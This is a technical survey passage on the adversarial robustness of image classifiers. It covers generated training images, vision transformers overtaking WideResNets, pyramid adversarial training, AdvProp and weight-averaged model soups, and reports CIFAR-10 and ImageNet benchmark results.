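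The test itself may account for part of the remaining 10%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and they estimate that about one in ten no longer fits its original label. Raghunathan and colleagues had argued that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, because people still recognise attacked images. This premise seems to hold for about 90% of 32×32-pixel images attacked at 8/255. No amount of data would help with the rest, because the attack has changed the correct label.

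The formula predicts nothing about fog or low contrast, because it was fitted only to clean and attacked images.

### Vision transformers overtake WideResNets

WideResNets led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for years, and many researchers thought vision transformers were unsuited to such small datasets. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) suspected that transformers had only needed more data. They trained ViTs with 2-pixel patches on the 50 million images that Wang, Pang and colleagues had released.

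| Network | Passes | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.4 | 71.3 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.8 | 72.2 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.9 | 72.5 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.8 | 75.0 |

For the same number of passes, ViT-B/2 is only 0.6 points more robust than the WideResNet, but it has a third of the weights and uses a little over half the compute per image. Much of the record comes from longer training. Wu and colleagues report a lead of 3.9 points over the previous best network, at 71.1%, but their comparison leaves out Bartoldson and colleagues' 74%, which would reduce the lead to about one point.

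Wu and colleagues also varied the proportion of generated images. Under a 40-step PGD attack, a ViT-B/2 trained only on real images reached 56.9% robust and 77.2% clean accuracy. With 90% generated images, it reached 73.8% and 94.4%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because they tested each network at the end of training, when robust overfitting has done the most damage to a network trained without generated images. But this overfitting probably doesn't explain most of the 17-point gain in clean accuracy, since WideResNet-28-10 lost only two points to it.

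Leaving out the real images barely changed accuracy (73.6% robust, 94.4% clean). By then, the generator had apparently captured nearly everything useful for this task in the 50,000 images.

### What remains of the clean-accuracy gap

Gowal and colleagues labelled their images with a standard WideResNet-28-10 that is 95.7% accurate on clean images. Robust networks of the same size from Wang, Pang and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 84.6% without generated images, 91.1% with one million, and 92.4% with 20 million and longer training. The gap between standard and robust networks fell from about 11 points to 3. This comparison is approximate because the networks come from different groups, but the fall is much larger than such differences usually produce.

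The robust ViT-L/2, at 95.8%, matches this standard network, but it is far larger and was trained for 10,000 passes on 50 million generated images. The match therefore does not show that robustness comes without a loss of accuracy. The best standard networks are close to 100% accurate on CIFAR-10. A fair baseline would be a standard ViT-L/2 trained on the same images, but Wu and colleagues' main comparisons do not include one.

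Raising β, the weight of the TRADES penalty, still increases robust accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy. For WideResNet-28-10 with a million generated images, raising β from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1%. For ViT-B/2, raising it from 2 to 3 increased robust accuracy by only 0.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

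These results favour the finite-sample account for clean images on CIFAR-10, because the network recovered much of the lost accuracy once it had enough examples. They don't show whether it would also recover the last few points.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

A search found no CIFAR-10-C scores for the same adversarially trained network with and without generated images. The main comparisons in this area cover only clean and adversarially attacked images. The evidence below is therefore indirect.

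*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) adversarially trained 6,466 small network designs and tested each on CIFAR-10-C. At the highest severity, the designs with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on every corruption except contrast. If generated images had the same effect as a better design, they would improve accuracy on most corruptions but do little for contrast. This is only a hint, because the study varied the architecture and not the data.

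Another approach is to assume that generated images improve accuracy on corrupted images as much as on clean ones. In Wang, Pang and colleagues' matched comparison, a million generated images raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points, removing 43% of the errors. The table applies the 6.6-point gain and the 43% error reduction separately to the accuracies that Ford and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained network, so its last two columns are estimates.

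| Test | Standard (%) | Adversarially trained (%) | If accuracy rises 6.6 points (%) | If errors fall by 43% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, all severities | 90.4 | 72.7 | 79 | 84 |
| Fog, highest severity | 76.6 | 44.2 | 51 | 68 |
| Contrast, all severities | 92.2 | 77.0 | 84 | 87 |

Under either assumption, the gap shrinks, but the robust network still trails by 5 to 11 points on average and by more in the thickest fog. The true gain could be larger or smaller, because a network can improve on clear photographs without improving on foggy ones. AdvXLCLIP-L performed almost as well as standard CLIP on clean images but lost far more of its score in fog.

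The standard network in this table had no generated images either, and it might also improve with them. Gowal and colleagues note a common belief that generated images do not help standard classifiers, but that belief concerns clean accuracy. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) uses the same million EDM images that Wang, Pang and colleagues released to improve accuracy on corruptions, combining them with style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. A robust network trained with generated images should therefore be compared with a standard network that was also trained with them.

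Differences in training recipe could also hide the effect of the generated images or be mistaken for it. In *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023), a modified form of adversarial training with a small perturbation budget of 2/255 scored 3.7 points higher on CIFAR-10-C than the best of eight other methods.

Current training recipes may leave out an augmentation that would help with fog. Wang, Pang and colleagues tried adding five kinds of augmentation to a million generated images. None improved robust accuracy, so they kept only random crops and flips. One of the five was AutoAugment, which in Yin and colleagues' tests improved a standard network's accuracy on noise without lowering it on fog or contrast. In Wang, Pang and colleagues' experiment, AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy by half a point and left clean accuracy unchanged. That loss might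 be acceptable to someone who also cares about fog, but the experiment did not measure accuracy on corrupted images.

Much of the missing evidence would take little effort to collect. Gowal and colleagues have released their networks and generated images, RobustBench distributes Sehwag and colleagues' networks, and CIFAR-10-C is public. Researchers would need to train only the standard networks with generated images and any robust networks needed to complete a matched pair.

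### Why generated images may leave out fog

A diffusion model learns to reproduce its training set, including how often each kind of image appears. If one in 200 CIFAR-10 training images were hazy, the training set would have 250 hazy images, and a perfect generator would produce 250,000 among 50 million. The classifier would see many more distinct hazy scenes, which could reduce overfitting on them. But they would still make up only 0.5% of each batch, and few would be as foggy as the worst images in CIFAR-10-C.

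A generator that made extra foggy images would also get a worse FID, a measure of image quality, because its output would no longer match the training set. For their million-image set, Wang, Pang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the 20% in each class that a standard classifier scored highest. This filter probably removed some hazy and low-contrast images, which tend to be harder to classify. They did not filter their larger sets.

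Sehwag and colleagues' bound does not guarantee robustness here either. It guarantees that robustness carries over when the test images are close to the generated ones, but the most severe fog moves a CIFAR-10 image about twenty times as far as the usual ℓ2 attack budget allows. At a distance near that, the bound would not rule out a complete loss of robustness.

Adding generated images, like adding AdvXL's web images, leaves the perturbation budget unchanged, so the network may still be insensitive to the small differences that make up a low-contrast picture.

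A recent extension of the method might not help with fog either. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) keep Wang, Pang and colleagues' recipe, which they still describe as the state of the art. During adversarial training, they also train the classifier to match its representations of attacked images to the diffusion model's internal representations. They report higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But they also found that classifiers built on diffusion representations are less sensitive to high frequencies, much like adversarially trained networks. On Yin and colleagues' account, reliance on low frequencies makes robust networks weak in fog, so copying these representations could preserve the weakness.

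### From small images to ImageNet

The early gains on ImageNet were much smaller. Gowal and colleagues added five million generated images to the adversarial training of a ResNet-152 at 4/255. After 200 passes, robust accuracy rose from 44.4% to 45.3% and clean accuracy stayed at about 68.8%. The robust gain was larger after 100 passes, at 2.3 points, so some of the benefit was faster training. A ResNet-50 gained only 0.2 points after 200 passes. Sehwag and colleagues found a gain of 0.3 points in both clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64 pixels.

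ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so there may be less overfitting for generated images to reduce. Gowal and colleagues suggest that limited network capacity also matters, which fits the larger gain for ResNet-152. The generators available in 2021 may also have been too weak. Huang and colleagues used four million images from a newer diffusion model to train ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, but both networks also started from strong pretrained weights.

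Results on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small images, show that the benefit of generated images depends heavily on the generator's training data. Wang, Pang and colleagues first trained EDM on TinyImageNet alone. A classifier trained with a million of its images reached 53.6% clean and 23.4% robust accuracy, about two points more than an earlier network trained without generated images. With images from a version of EDM trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy rose to 65.2% and 31.3%. That version had learned from many more real photographs, and its images gave the classifier some of the extra information. Generated images might also improve accuracy in fog if the generator's training set contained enough foggy photographs.

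CIFAR-10 is still good for testing whether generated images close the gap on fog, because researchers can train every network in the comparison and vary the number of images from zero to 50 million. If the gap remained however many images they used, that would show that more images of the same kind are not enough on this dataset. If the gap closed, they would need to repeat the experiment on ImageNet, because even a large improvement on small images may not carry over to full-sized ones. Kireev and colleagues' gains from tuning the budget mostly disappeared on ImageNet.

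## Pyramid adversarial training of vision transformers

Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2021), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the attack used in training rather than using web or generated images. The usual attacker can make only small changes to individual pixels. Theirs can also brighten, darken or tint whole blocks of an image by far more than the usual budget allows, and the network trains on both clean and attacked images. A ViT-B trained this way on ImageNet outperformed a standard ViT-B on both clean and corrupted images. The researchers did not set out to show that the network also resists attacks. If it does, the result would be strong evidence against the conflict.

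### Large changes to blocks, small changes to pixels

Ordinary adversarial training counts only the loss on attacked images. Herrmann and colleagues add the loss on the clean image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,\tilde x,y)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in P}L(\theta,\tilde x+\delta,y)+f(\theta)\Big]$$

Here x̃ is the image after ordinary data augmentation, λ sets how much the attacked image counts, P is the set of permitted perturbations and f is a penalty on the weights.

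Simply making pixel attacks stronger did not work, because clean accuracy eventually fell as the budget or the number of steps grew. An attacker who can change every pixel freely by a large amount can destroy the object in the picture. Brightening the whole image can move it just as far in ℓ2 distance, but the object stays recognisable because the pixels move together. The pyramid attack therefore combines small, free changes with large changes that all the pixels in a block share:

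$$x^a = C\Big(\tilde x+\sum_{s\in S} m_s\cdot\mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon_s}(\delta_s)\Big)$$

At scale s, the perturbation δ_s has one value per colour channel for each block of s×s pixels. The clip keeps that value between −ε_s and ε_s, and the multiplier m_s enlarges it. C returns the sum to the valid range for an image. The default attack uses three scales with the same clip of 6/255. For a 224×224 image, this gives:

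| Block size | Values the attacker can set | Multiplier | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 147 | 20 | 120/255 |
| 16×16 | 588 | 10 | 60/255 |
| Single pixel | 150,528 | 1 | 6/255 |

The attacker can turn a mid-grey block almost white or almost black. The changes also add up. A colour value of 100 becomes 134 if the attacker raises its large block by 50, lowers its small block by 20 and raises the pixel itself by 4. The 16×16 blocks coincide with this ViT-B's input patches.

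The finest level alone includes every perturbation in the usual 4/255 test on ImageNet, so a network that resisted every pyramid perturbation would also pass that test. But training only approximates the worst case, and two details of the method weaken the approximation or change what the network learns from it.

### Random labels and matched Dropout

Attacks in adversarial training usually raise the loss on the correct label. Herrmann and colleagues found that with vision transformers this caused label leaking. Because the perturbation depends on the correct label, the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation and do better on attacked images than on clean ones. They instead pick a random label for each image and use an attack that pushes the network's prediction toward it.

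The random target probably makes this attack weaker than one that counts any wrong label as a success, as AutoAttack does. Given a picture of a tabby cat, AutoAttack could succeed by making the model predict a similar breed, while an attack with a random target might have to make it predict a fire engine.

The other detail concerns dropout and stochastic depth, two common ways to prevent overfitting. Dropout switches off random units during training, and stochastic depth skips random layers. Herrmann and colleagues used a probability of 0.1 for both. Researchers usually turn both off when they generate adversarial examples and train on them. Training on clean images then updates only part of the network at each step, while training on adversarial examples updates all of it. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this mismatch improves accuracy under attack at the expense of clean accuracy, because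 testing also uses the whole network.

Their solution, matched Dropout, uses the same reduced network to process the clean image, generate the attack and process the attacked image. If M(θ) is the network with those units and layers switched off, the two main terms of the loss become

$$L(M(\theta),\tilde x,y)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in P}L(M(\theta),\tilde x+\delta,y)$$

### Results for ViT-B

All the networks below are ViT-B/16, the version with 16-pixel patches, trained only on ImageNet, with RandAugment. The pixel attack uses a budget of 4/255. All columns give accuracy in per cent except mCE, for which lower is better.

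| Added to standard training | Clean | mCE | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.92 | 52.46 | 17.48 | 29.30 | 38.24 |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72 | 52.83 | 17.81 | 28.72 | 39.01 |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06 | 52.49 | 19.15 | 29.41 | 39.78 |
| Pixel attacks | 80.42 | 47.68 | 19.15 | 30.11 | 45.39 |
| Pyramid attacks | 81.71 | 44.99 | 22.99 | 32.92 | 47.66 |

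Adversarial training with pyramid attacks lowered mean corruption error (mCE) by 7.5 points and raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Training with random noise of the same pyramid structure left mCE unchanged, so the improvement in mCE depends on choosing the perturbations adversarially. Training with pixel attacks lowered mCE by 4.8 points, so nearly two thirds of the improvement did not require the pyramid.

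Training with either kind of attack also improved results on difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) and unusual viewpoints (ObjectNet), where Liu and colleagues' robust networks did worse than standard ones. Liu and colleagues trained their ViT-B with the same pixel budget of 4/255, but its mCE was 63.4, almost 16 points higher than with the pixel attacks here. The recipes differ in several ways; for example, only Herrmann and colleagues kept clean images in the loss.

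Herrmann and colleagues' baseline also helps to explain why adversarial training improved ViT-B's corruption score in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Their standard ViT-B, trained with RandAugment, has an mCE of 52.5, compared with 65.7 for Liu and colleagues' standard ViT-B. It even beats Liu and colleagues' robust ViT-B by about 11 points. This supports the suspicion that Liu and colleagues' standard network was a weak baseline.

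Herrmann and colleagues also reported an mCE of 41.4, a record at the time for networks trained without extra data. This figure is not comparable with the 52.5 baseline because they chose the preprocessing, fine-tuning and Dropout settings that worked best on ImageNet-C.

### More data and other architectures

The improvement remained when Herrmann and colleagues used attacks only during pretraining on ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images at 512×512 pixels. Pixel attacks lowered the mCE from 46.69 to 43.31 and raised clean accuracy from 84.42% to 84.82%. Pyramid attacks lowered the mCE further, to 40.85, and raised clean accuracy to 85.35%.

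The pyramid's benefit on corruptions was 5.8 points, compared with 7.5 for training on ImageNet alone. The image sizes differ, so this does not show that the benefit shrinks with more data. When the researchers fine-tuned the ImageNet-only networks on clean images at 384×384 pixels, the benefit was 10.4 points.

These results also show that corruption accuracy gained from adversarial pretraining can persist after fine-tuning on clean images. The model might still lose its resistance to attacks, since fine-tuning no longer trains it to resist them.

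Three other architectures gave mixed results. MLP-Mixer processes patches with fully connected layers instead of attention, and Discrete ViT also represents the image as discrete tokens.

| Network | Clean, no attacks | Clean, pixel | Clean, pyramid | mCE, no attacks | mCE, pixel | mCE, pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.70 | 77.37 | 77.48 | 74.90 | 66.88 | 66.77 |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.27 | 77.17 | 79.29 | 58.50 | 57.68 | 52.88 |
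| Discrete ViT | 79.88 | 80.08 | 80.43 | 49.43 | 48.93 | 47.30 |

Pixel attacks produced almost all of the improvement for ResNet-50. For MLP-Mixer, pixel attacks lowered clean accuracy and barely helped with corruptions, while pyramid attacks clearly improved both, so the method does not depend on attention. In these experiments, the pyramid was most useful for networks that divide images into patches, though one convolutional network is too few to generalize from.

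### How much depends on Dropout

Matched Dropout seems like a minor detail, but the result on corruptions depends on it:

| Training | Clean (%) | mCE | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 79.92 | 52.46 | 17.48 | 38.24 | 29.08 |
| Pixel attacks, matched Dropout | 80.42 | 47.68 | 19.15 | 45.39 | 34.40 |
| Pixel attacks, no Dropout on attacked images | 79.35 | 51.45 | 15.27 | 47.83 | 35.77 |
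| Pyramid attacks, matched Dropout | 81.71 | 44.99 | 22.99 | 47.66 | 36.77 |
| Pyramid attacks, no Dropout on attacked images | 79.43 | 54.70 | 14.13 | 52.34 | 40.25 |

Without matched Dropout, pyramid training gives an mCE of 54.70, worse than training without attacks. The mCE is 9.7 points lower with matched Dropout, a larger difference than the method's improvement over the baseline.

Like the robust networks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the unmatched pyramid network does better on art and sketches but worse on clean images, corruptions and difficult photographs. According to Herrmann and colleagues, leaving Dropout unmatched favours accuracy under attack. Matching Dropout may therefore have improved corruption accuracy by giving up some adversarial robustness, in which case the conflict would remain. Testing the matched and unmatched networks under the same attack would show whether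 this happened.

The pyramid's block levels seem to matter most for clean accuracy, and its pixel level for corruption robustness. An attack on 16×16 blocks alone gave 81.20% clean accuracy but an mCE of 50.30. Adding the pixel level lowered mCE to 45.27, and then adding 32×32 blocks lowered it only slightly more, to 44.99.

The effect of training with pixel attacks also depends on data augmentation, at least for small networks. For ViT-Ti, a much smaller transformer, it raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points with weak RandAugment but lowered it by 1.5 points with a stronger version. Training with pyramid attacks improved clean accuracy and mCE in both cases.

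### One perturbation for the whole dataset

Pyramid training is slow. With a five-step attack, each update takes about seven times as much compute as a standard update, because it needs five passes to make the attacked images and two more to train on the clean and attacked versions. Herrmann and colleagues note that training the standard ViT-B for longer did not improve it, so extra compute alone does not explain their results.

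Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, reduced the cost by using one perturbation for every image:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta\in P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]$$

The maximum is now taken outside the average, so all images share a single pattern. This attack is weaker than one tailored to each image, because no single pattern can be the worst one for every image. But training the network already produces the gradients needed to update the pattern, so the attack needs no separate passes. Training takes about twice as much compute as standard training.

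They compared the methods on ViT-S with strong augmentation. The times are for eight A100 processors.

| Training | Hours | Clean (%) | Reported mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.7 | 79.84 | 42.2 |
| Pyramid, 1 step | 36.5 | 79.46 | 40.4 |
| Pyramid, 3 steps | 61.8 | 80.19 | 38.9 |
| Pyramid, 5 steps | 88.9 | 80.10 | 38.8 |
| Universal pyramid, clip 8/255 | 26.6 | 80.28 | 41.0 |
| Universal pyramid, clip 12/255 | 26.6 | 80.04 | 40.4 |

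Chiang and colleagues' mCE values are probably not on the same scale as Herrmann and colleagues'. Their standard ViT-S has an mCE ten points lower than Herrmann and colleagues' standard ViT-B, despite almost identical clean accuracy, which suggests that they did not divide the errors by AlexNet's. Comparisons within the table are still useful.

An independent test of the original method, included in the table, found smaller benefits. Five-step pyramid training cut corruption error by 8%, compared with 14% for Herrmann and colleagues' ViT-B, and raised clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. With weak augmentation, the best pyramid result was a 1.9-point gain in clean accuracy. Pyramid training and ordinary augmentation therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit on clean images.

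The universal version matched the original on clean accuracy but improved corruption robustness only about a third to a half as much. It also needed both main parts of the method. Removing the clean loss lowered clean accuracy to 78.1%, and using pixel changes alone left it slightly below standard training at every clip size with a reported result.

Chiang and colleagues also found that the universal attack raised the network's error rate during training much less than the attack tailored to each image, even though the universal perturbation was clipped at a larger size. Training against a weak attack can therefore improve accuracy on corrupted images, so a good ImageNet-C score is not a sign that a network would resist a strong attack.

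### Low-frequency noise

Yin and colleagues had found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network handled low-frequency noise worse than a standard one. Herrmann and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet, adding noise restricted to low or high frequencies and widening the band while keeping the ℓ2 norm fixed. The networks trained with either pixel or pyramid attacks were generally more robust than the baseline, and the pyramid network handled low-frequency noise better than the pixel network.

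A likely reason is that the perturbations contain large blocks of changed colour, which consist mostly of low frequencies. Herrmann and colleagues found that pyramid attacks are even more concentrated in low frequencies than random pyramid noise is.

In the earlier example, a pyramid attacker can reverse both the image's fine texture and its broad gradation of amplitude 40, whereas a pixel attacker could reverse only the texture. Outlines are harder to remove if they are finer than the blocks and differ from their surroundings by much more than 6 levels. The researchers found that pixel-level attacks on the pyramid network showed structures such as a dog's legs and back, which would fit a reliance on such outlines. They infer that the network focuses on shape.

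Pyramid training might also help with fog, which is a broad, low-frequency change too. The main results give only mCE, an average over corruptions, so they don't show whether it does. Better resistance to low-frequency noise does not guarantee better accuracy in fog, since Yin and colleagues' network became worse on fog after training on such noise.

The published mCE makes a very large loss on fog and contrast unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. If the pyramid ViT-B had lost as much on these two corruptions as CrossViT-18 did, its mean error over the other 13 would have had to fall by about 14.5 points to produce that mCE.

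### Which trade-off the method breaks

Herrmann and colleagues say that their method breaks the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to natural changes such as corruptions, art and unusual viewpoints. Their ViT-B supports this, because it beats the standard network on all of these tests. But they say they are not concerned with adversarial robustness, so their claim does not address the conflict between adversarial and corruption robustness.

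Adding clean images to the loss can make a network less resistant to attacks. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.9 on clean images and 1.6 on attacked images, while another has losses of 0.6 and 1.8. Training on attacked images alone favours the first set. The joint loss is the clean loss plus λ times the attacked loss. With λ = 1, the joint losses are 2.5 and 2.4, so training favours the second set, which is less robust to attacks. With λ = 2, they are 4.1 and 4.2, so training favours the first set again.

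Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, measured a large effect of this kind on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-152 with a budget of 16/255 and tested it with a 2,000-step attack toward random labels. Training on attacked images alone gave 39.2% robust accuracy, while training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images gave 20.9%. The mixed network's accuracy also kept falling as the attack took more steps, so a short attack would have overestimated its robustness.

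They traced much of this loss to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different means and variances, so statistics from a mixed batch fit neither kind well. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) also shows this difference for a smaller ResNet.

Xie and Yuille then gave clean and attacked images separate normalisation layers and shared all the other weights. The network had 79.3% clean accuracy with the layers for clean images and 38.3% robust accuracy with the layers for attacked images. Both results are good, but they come from two versions of the network. Nobody knows in advance whether a new image has been attacked, and *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) points out that getting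 the best result on both kinds of image would need an oracle to choose the layers. Adapters, small modules added to a network, can separate clean and adversarial processing in transformers.

AdvProp, the main predecessor of pyramid training, uses the same separation to improve accuracy when there is no attacker. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks, with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, then dropped the layers for attacked images at test time. The method lowered mCE for all eight model sizes, by 4.5 points for the smallest, 7.0 for the second largest (B6) and 6.5 for the largest (B7), which went from 59.4 to 52.9.

 

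Separate layers were responsible for only about half of this improvement, as a B7 trained on the same mixture with ordinary batch normalisation still reached an mCE of 56.0. On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues found almost the same corruption accuracy for AdvProp (82.9%) and ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training with a tuned perturbation budget (82.7%), although AdvProp had higher clean accuracy (94.7% against 93.3%). AdvProp also needs much more compute, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp loses much of its accuracy when training is shortened to offset the compute used by the attacks.

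AdvProp drops the layers used for attacked images, which were the ones that gave strong protection against attacks in Xie and Yuille's experiment. Xie and colleagues therefore show that adversarial examples can improve corruption accuracy, but they don't show that the finished network resists attacks.

Vision transformers do not use batch normalisation, so pyramid training may not lose as much protection as Xie and Yuille's mixed network did. A clean term in the loss does not rule out strong robustness either, since TRADES also has one and has produced some of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. How robust the network becomes depends on the weight of each term and the strength of the attack during training, so it can only be determined by testing.

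A search found no AutoAttack results for the pyramid-trained ViTs, the universal version or AdvProp's EfficientNets. Liu and colleagues' robust ViT-B has 49.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and an mCE of 63.4. If the pyramid-trained ViT-B, which has an mCE of 45.0, came close to that robust accuracy, it would be strong evidence that this architecture can largely avoid the conflict. If its robust accuracy were near zero, pyramid training would be better described as a very effective form of data augmentation.

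## Averaging the weights of robust and standard models

Researchers have combined a standard network with an adversarially trained one by averaging their weights after training. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original, and the proportions can be changed without further training. If some proportion kept both the robust network's resistance to attack and the standard network's accuracy on corrupted images, the conflict would largely disappear.

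### When averaged weights give a working network

A model soup is one network whose weights are a weighted average of several networks' weights. If n networks of the same architecture have weights θ¹ to θⁿ, then

$$\theta^{w}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta^{i},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1$$

Suppose a weight is 0.8 in a standard network and 0.2 in a robust one. In a soup of one quarter standard and three quarters robust network, that weight is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. The shares $w_i$ may also be negative or above 1, which places the soup beyond one of the networks on the line through both.

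Averaging the weights of two working networks can produce a network that doesn't work. For example, a network with two hidden units can output the positive part of its first input minus the positive part of its second. In network A, the first unit receives the first input and has an output weight of +1, and the second unit receives the second input and has an output weight of −1. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. A and B compute the same function, but averaging their weights makes both output weights 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

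Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026), in *Self-Soupervision*, state the condition that makes two networks suitable for averaging, called linear mode connectivity. For every share λ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{acc}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_A)+\lambda\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_B)$$

The mixture's accuracy must be at least the average of the two networks' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. In all the known cases listed, the networks started from the same trained weights. Their units then probably keep similar roles, and the networks stay in one connected region of low loss. Networks trained separately usually end in different regions, and the survey *Deep Model Fusion* (2023) describes the barrier of high loss on the straight line between them.

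In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained one standard and one adversarial ViT-B on ImageNet from separate random starts, then averaged their weights in different proportions. The adversarial network had 76.9% clean accuracy and 56.2% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at 4/255. Moving its weights a tenth of the way toward the standard network's weights cut these to 28.7% and 8.6%. Halfway between the two networks, clean accuracy was 0.14%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

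Robustness can also drop along a path where loss on clean images stays low. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that this happens on paths found by standard training, and that adversarial training can find a path without the drop. *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) found the same problem even between two robust networks, one ℓ∞-trained and one ℓ2-trained. Along an ordinary path joining them, accuracy was low under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

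### A matched pair of ViT-Bs

The exception in Liu and colleagues' benchmark was a ViT-B whose ImageNet-C score rose with adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues' two separately trained ViT-Bs, which are well matched because both used the same recipe with heavy augmentation, did not show this gain. The standard network scored 64.5% on ImageNet-C, and the robust one scored 9 points lower, at 55.4%. But this robust network performs better under attack than Liu and colleagues' did.

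### Fine-tuning one robust network in several directions

To get networks that can be averaged, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, started from a single robust one:

1. Train a network against attacks in one norm, for example ℓ∞.
2. Fine-tune copies of it briefly, each against attacks in a different norm or on clean images.
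3. Average the original and the copies in any chosen proportions.

Brief fine-tuning is enough because the network is already robust to something. They note that it does not work well from a standard network.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used copies of a WideResNet-28-10, each fine-tuned for 10 passes over the training data. As the proportions of two networks in the mixture changed, robustness shifted smoothly from one kind to the other. For similar norms, such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞, some mixtures resisted an attack better than the network trained against it. The mixture with the best ℓ∞ robustness was 90% the ℓ∞ network and 10% its ℓ2 copy.

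Mixing weights did not match joint training when the network had to resist ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The best mixture classified 42.0% of images correctly under all three, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on whichever attack caused the highest loss. The advantage of mixing is that users can change the balance later without training again.

These gains came from mixing robust networks with each other. When Croce and colleagues mixed a robust ImageNet ViT-B with a copy fine-tuned on clean images, clean accuracy rose but robust accuracy fell.

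### One mixture for every test, or one for each

The researchers then looked for mixtures that do well on natural changes to images. They mixed the ℓ∞-robust ViT-B, its ℓ2 and ℓ1 copies, and a copy fine-tuned on clean images for 100 passes. They tried 460 mixtures, with shares from −0.4 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2. One possible mixture is 0.8 of the clean copy, 0.4 of the ℓ∞ network, −0.2 of the ℓ2 copy and none of the ℓ1 copy.

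They scored every mixture on about 1,000 labelled images from each of eight test sets. They then chose the single mixture with the best average over all eight, and also a separate mixture for each set. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Conflict Stimuli contains images whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another.

| ViT-B | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Conflict Stimuli | Average of eight sets |
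|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.6 | 64.5 | 47.9 | 30.5 | 55.8 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 76.9 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 59.5 | 56.1 |
| One mixture for all sets | 82.5 | 66.8 | 53.8 | 38.5 | 59.5 |
| A separate mixture for each set | 82.3 | 69.3 | 56.4 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| Pyramid training | 83.1 | 67.0 | 51.8 | 37.3 | 58.9 |
| AdvProp | 83.4 | 70.4 | 53.0 | 39.0 | 60.1 |

The average of 64.2% is the most impressive figure, but no single network achieved it. It averages the scores of eight networks, each chosen using labelled examples of the change it would face. Some of these networks were very different. The best mixtures for ImageNet-C gave the clean copy a share of 0.8 or 1, while the best for Conflict Stimuli gave it −0.4. The Conflict Stimuli score is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used all 1,280 of its images to choose the mixture.

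The fixed mixture is the fair test of whether one model can do well on every benchmark. It beats the standard network by 2.4 points on ImageNet-C and loses almost nothing on clean images, but it doesn't beat pyramid training or AdvProp on corruptions. Its exact ImageNet-C score is partly luck. The three best mixtures have averages within 0.02 points of each other, but they score 66.8%, 68.8% and 67.6% on ImageNet-C.

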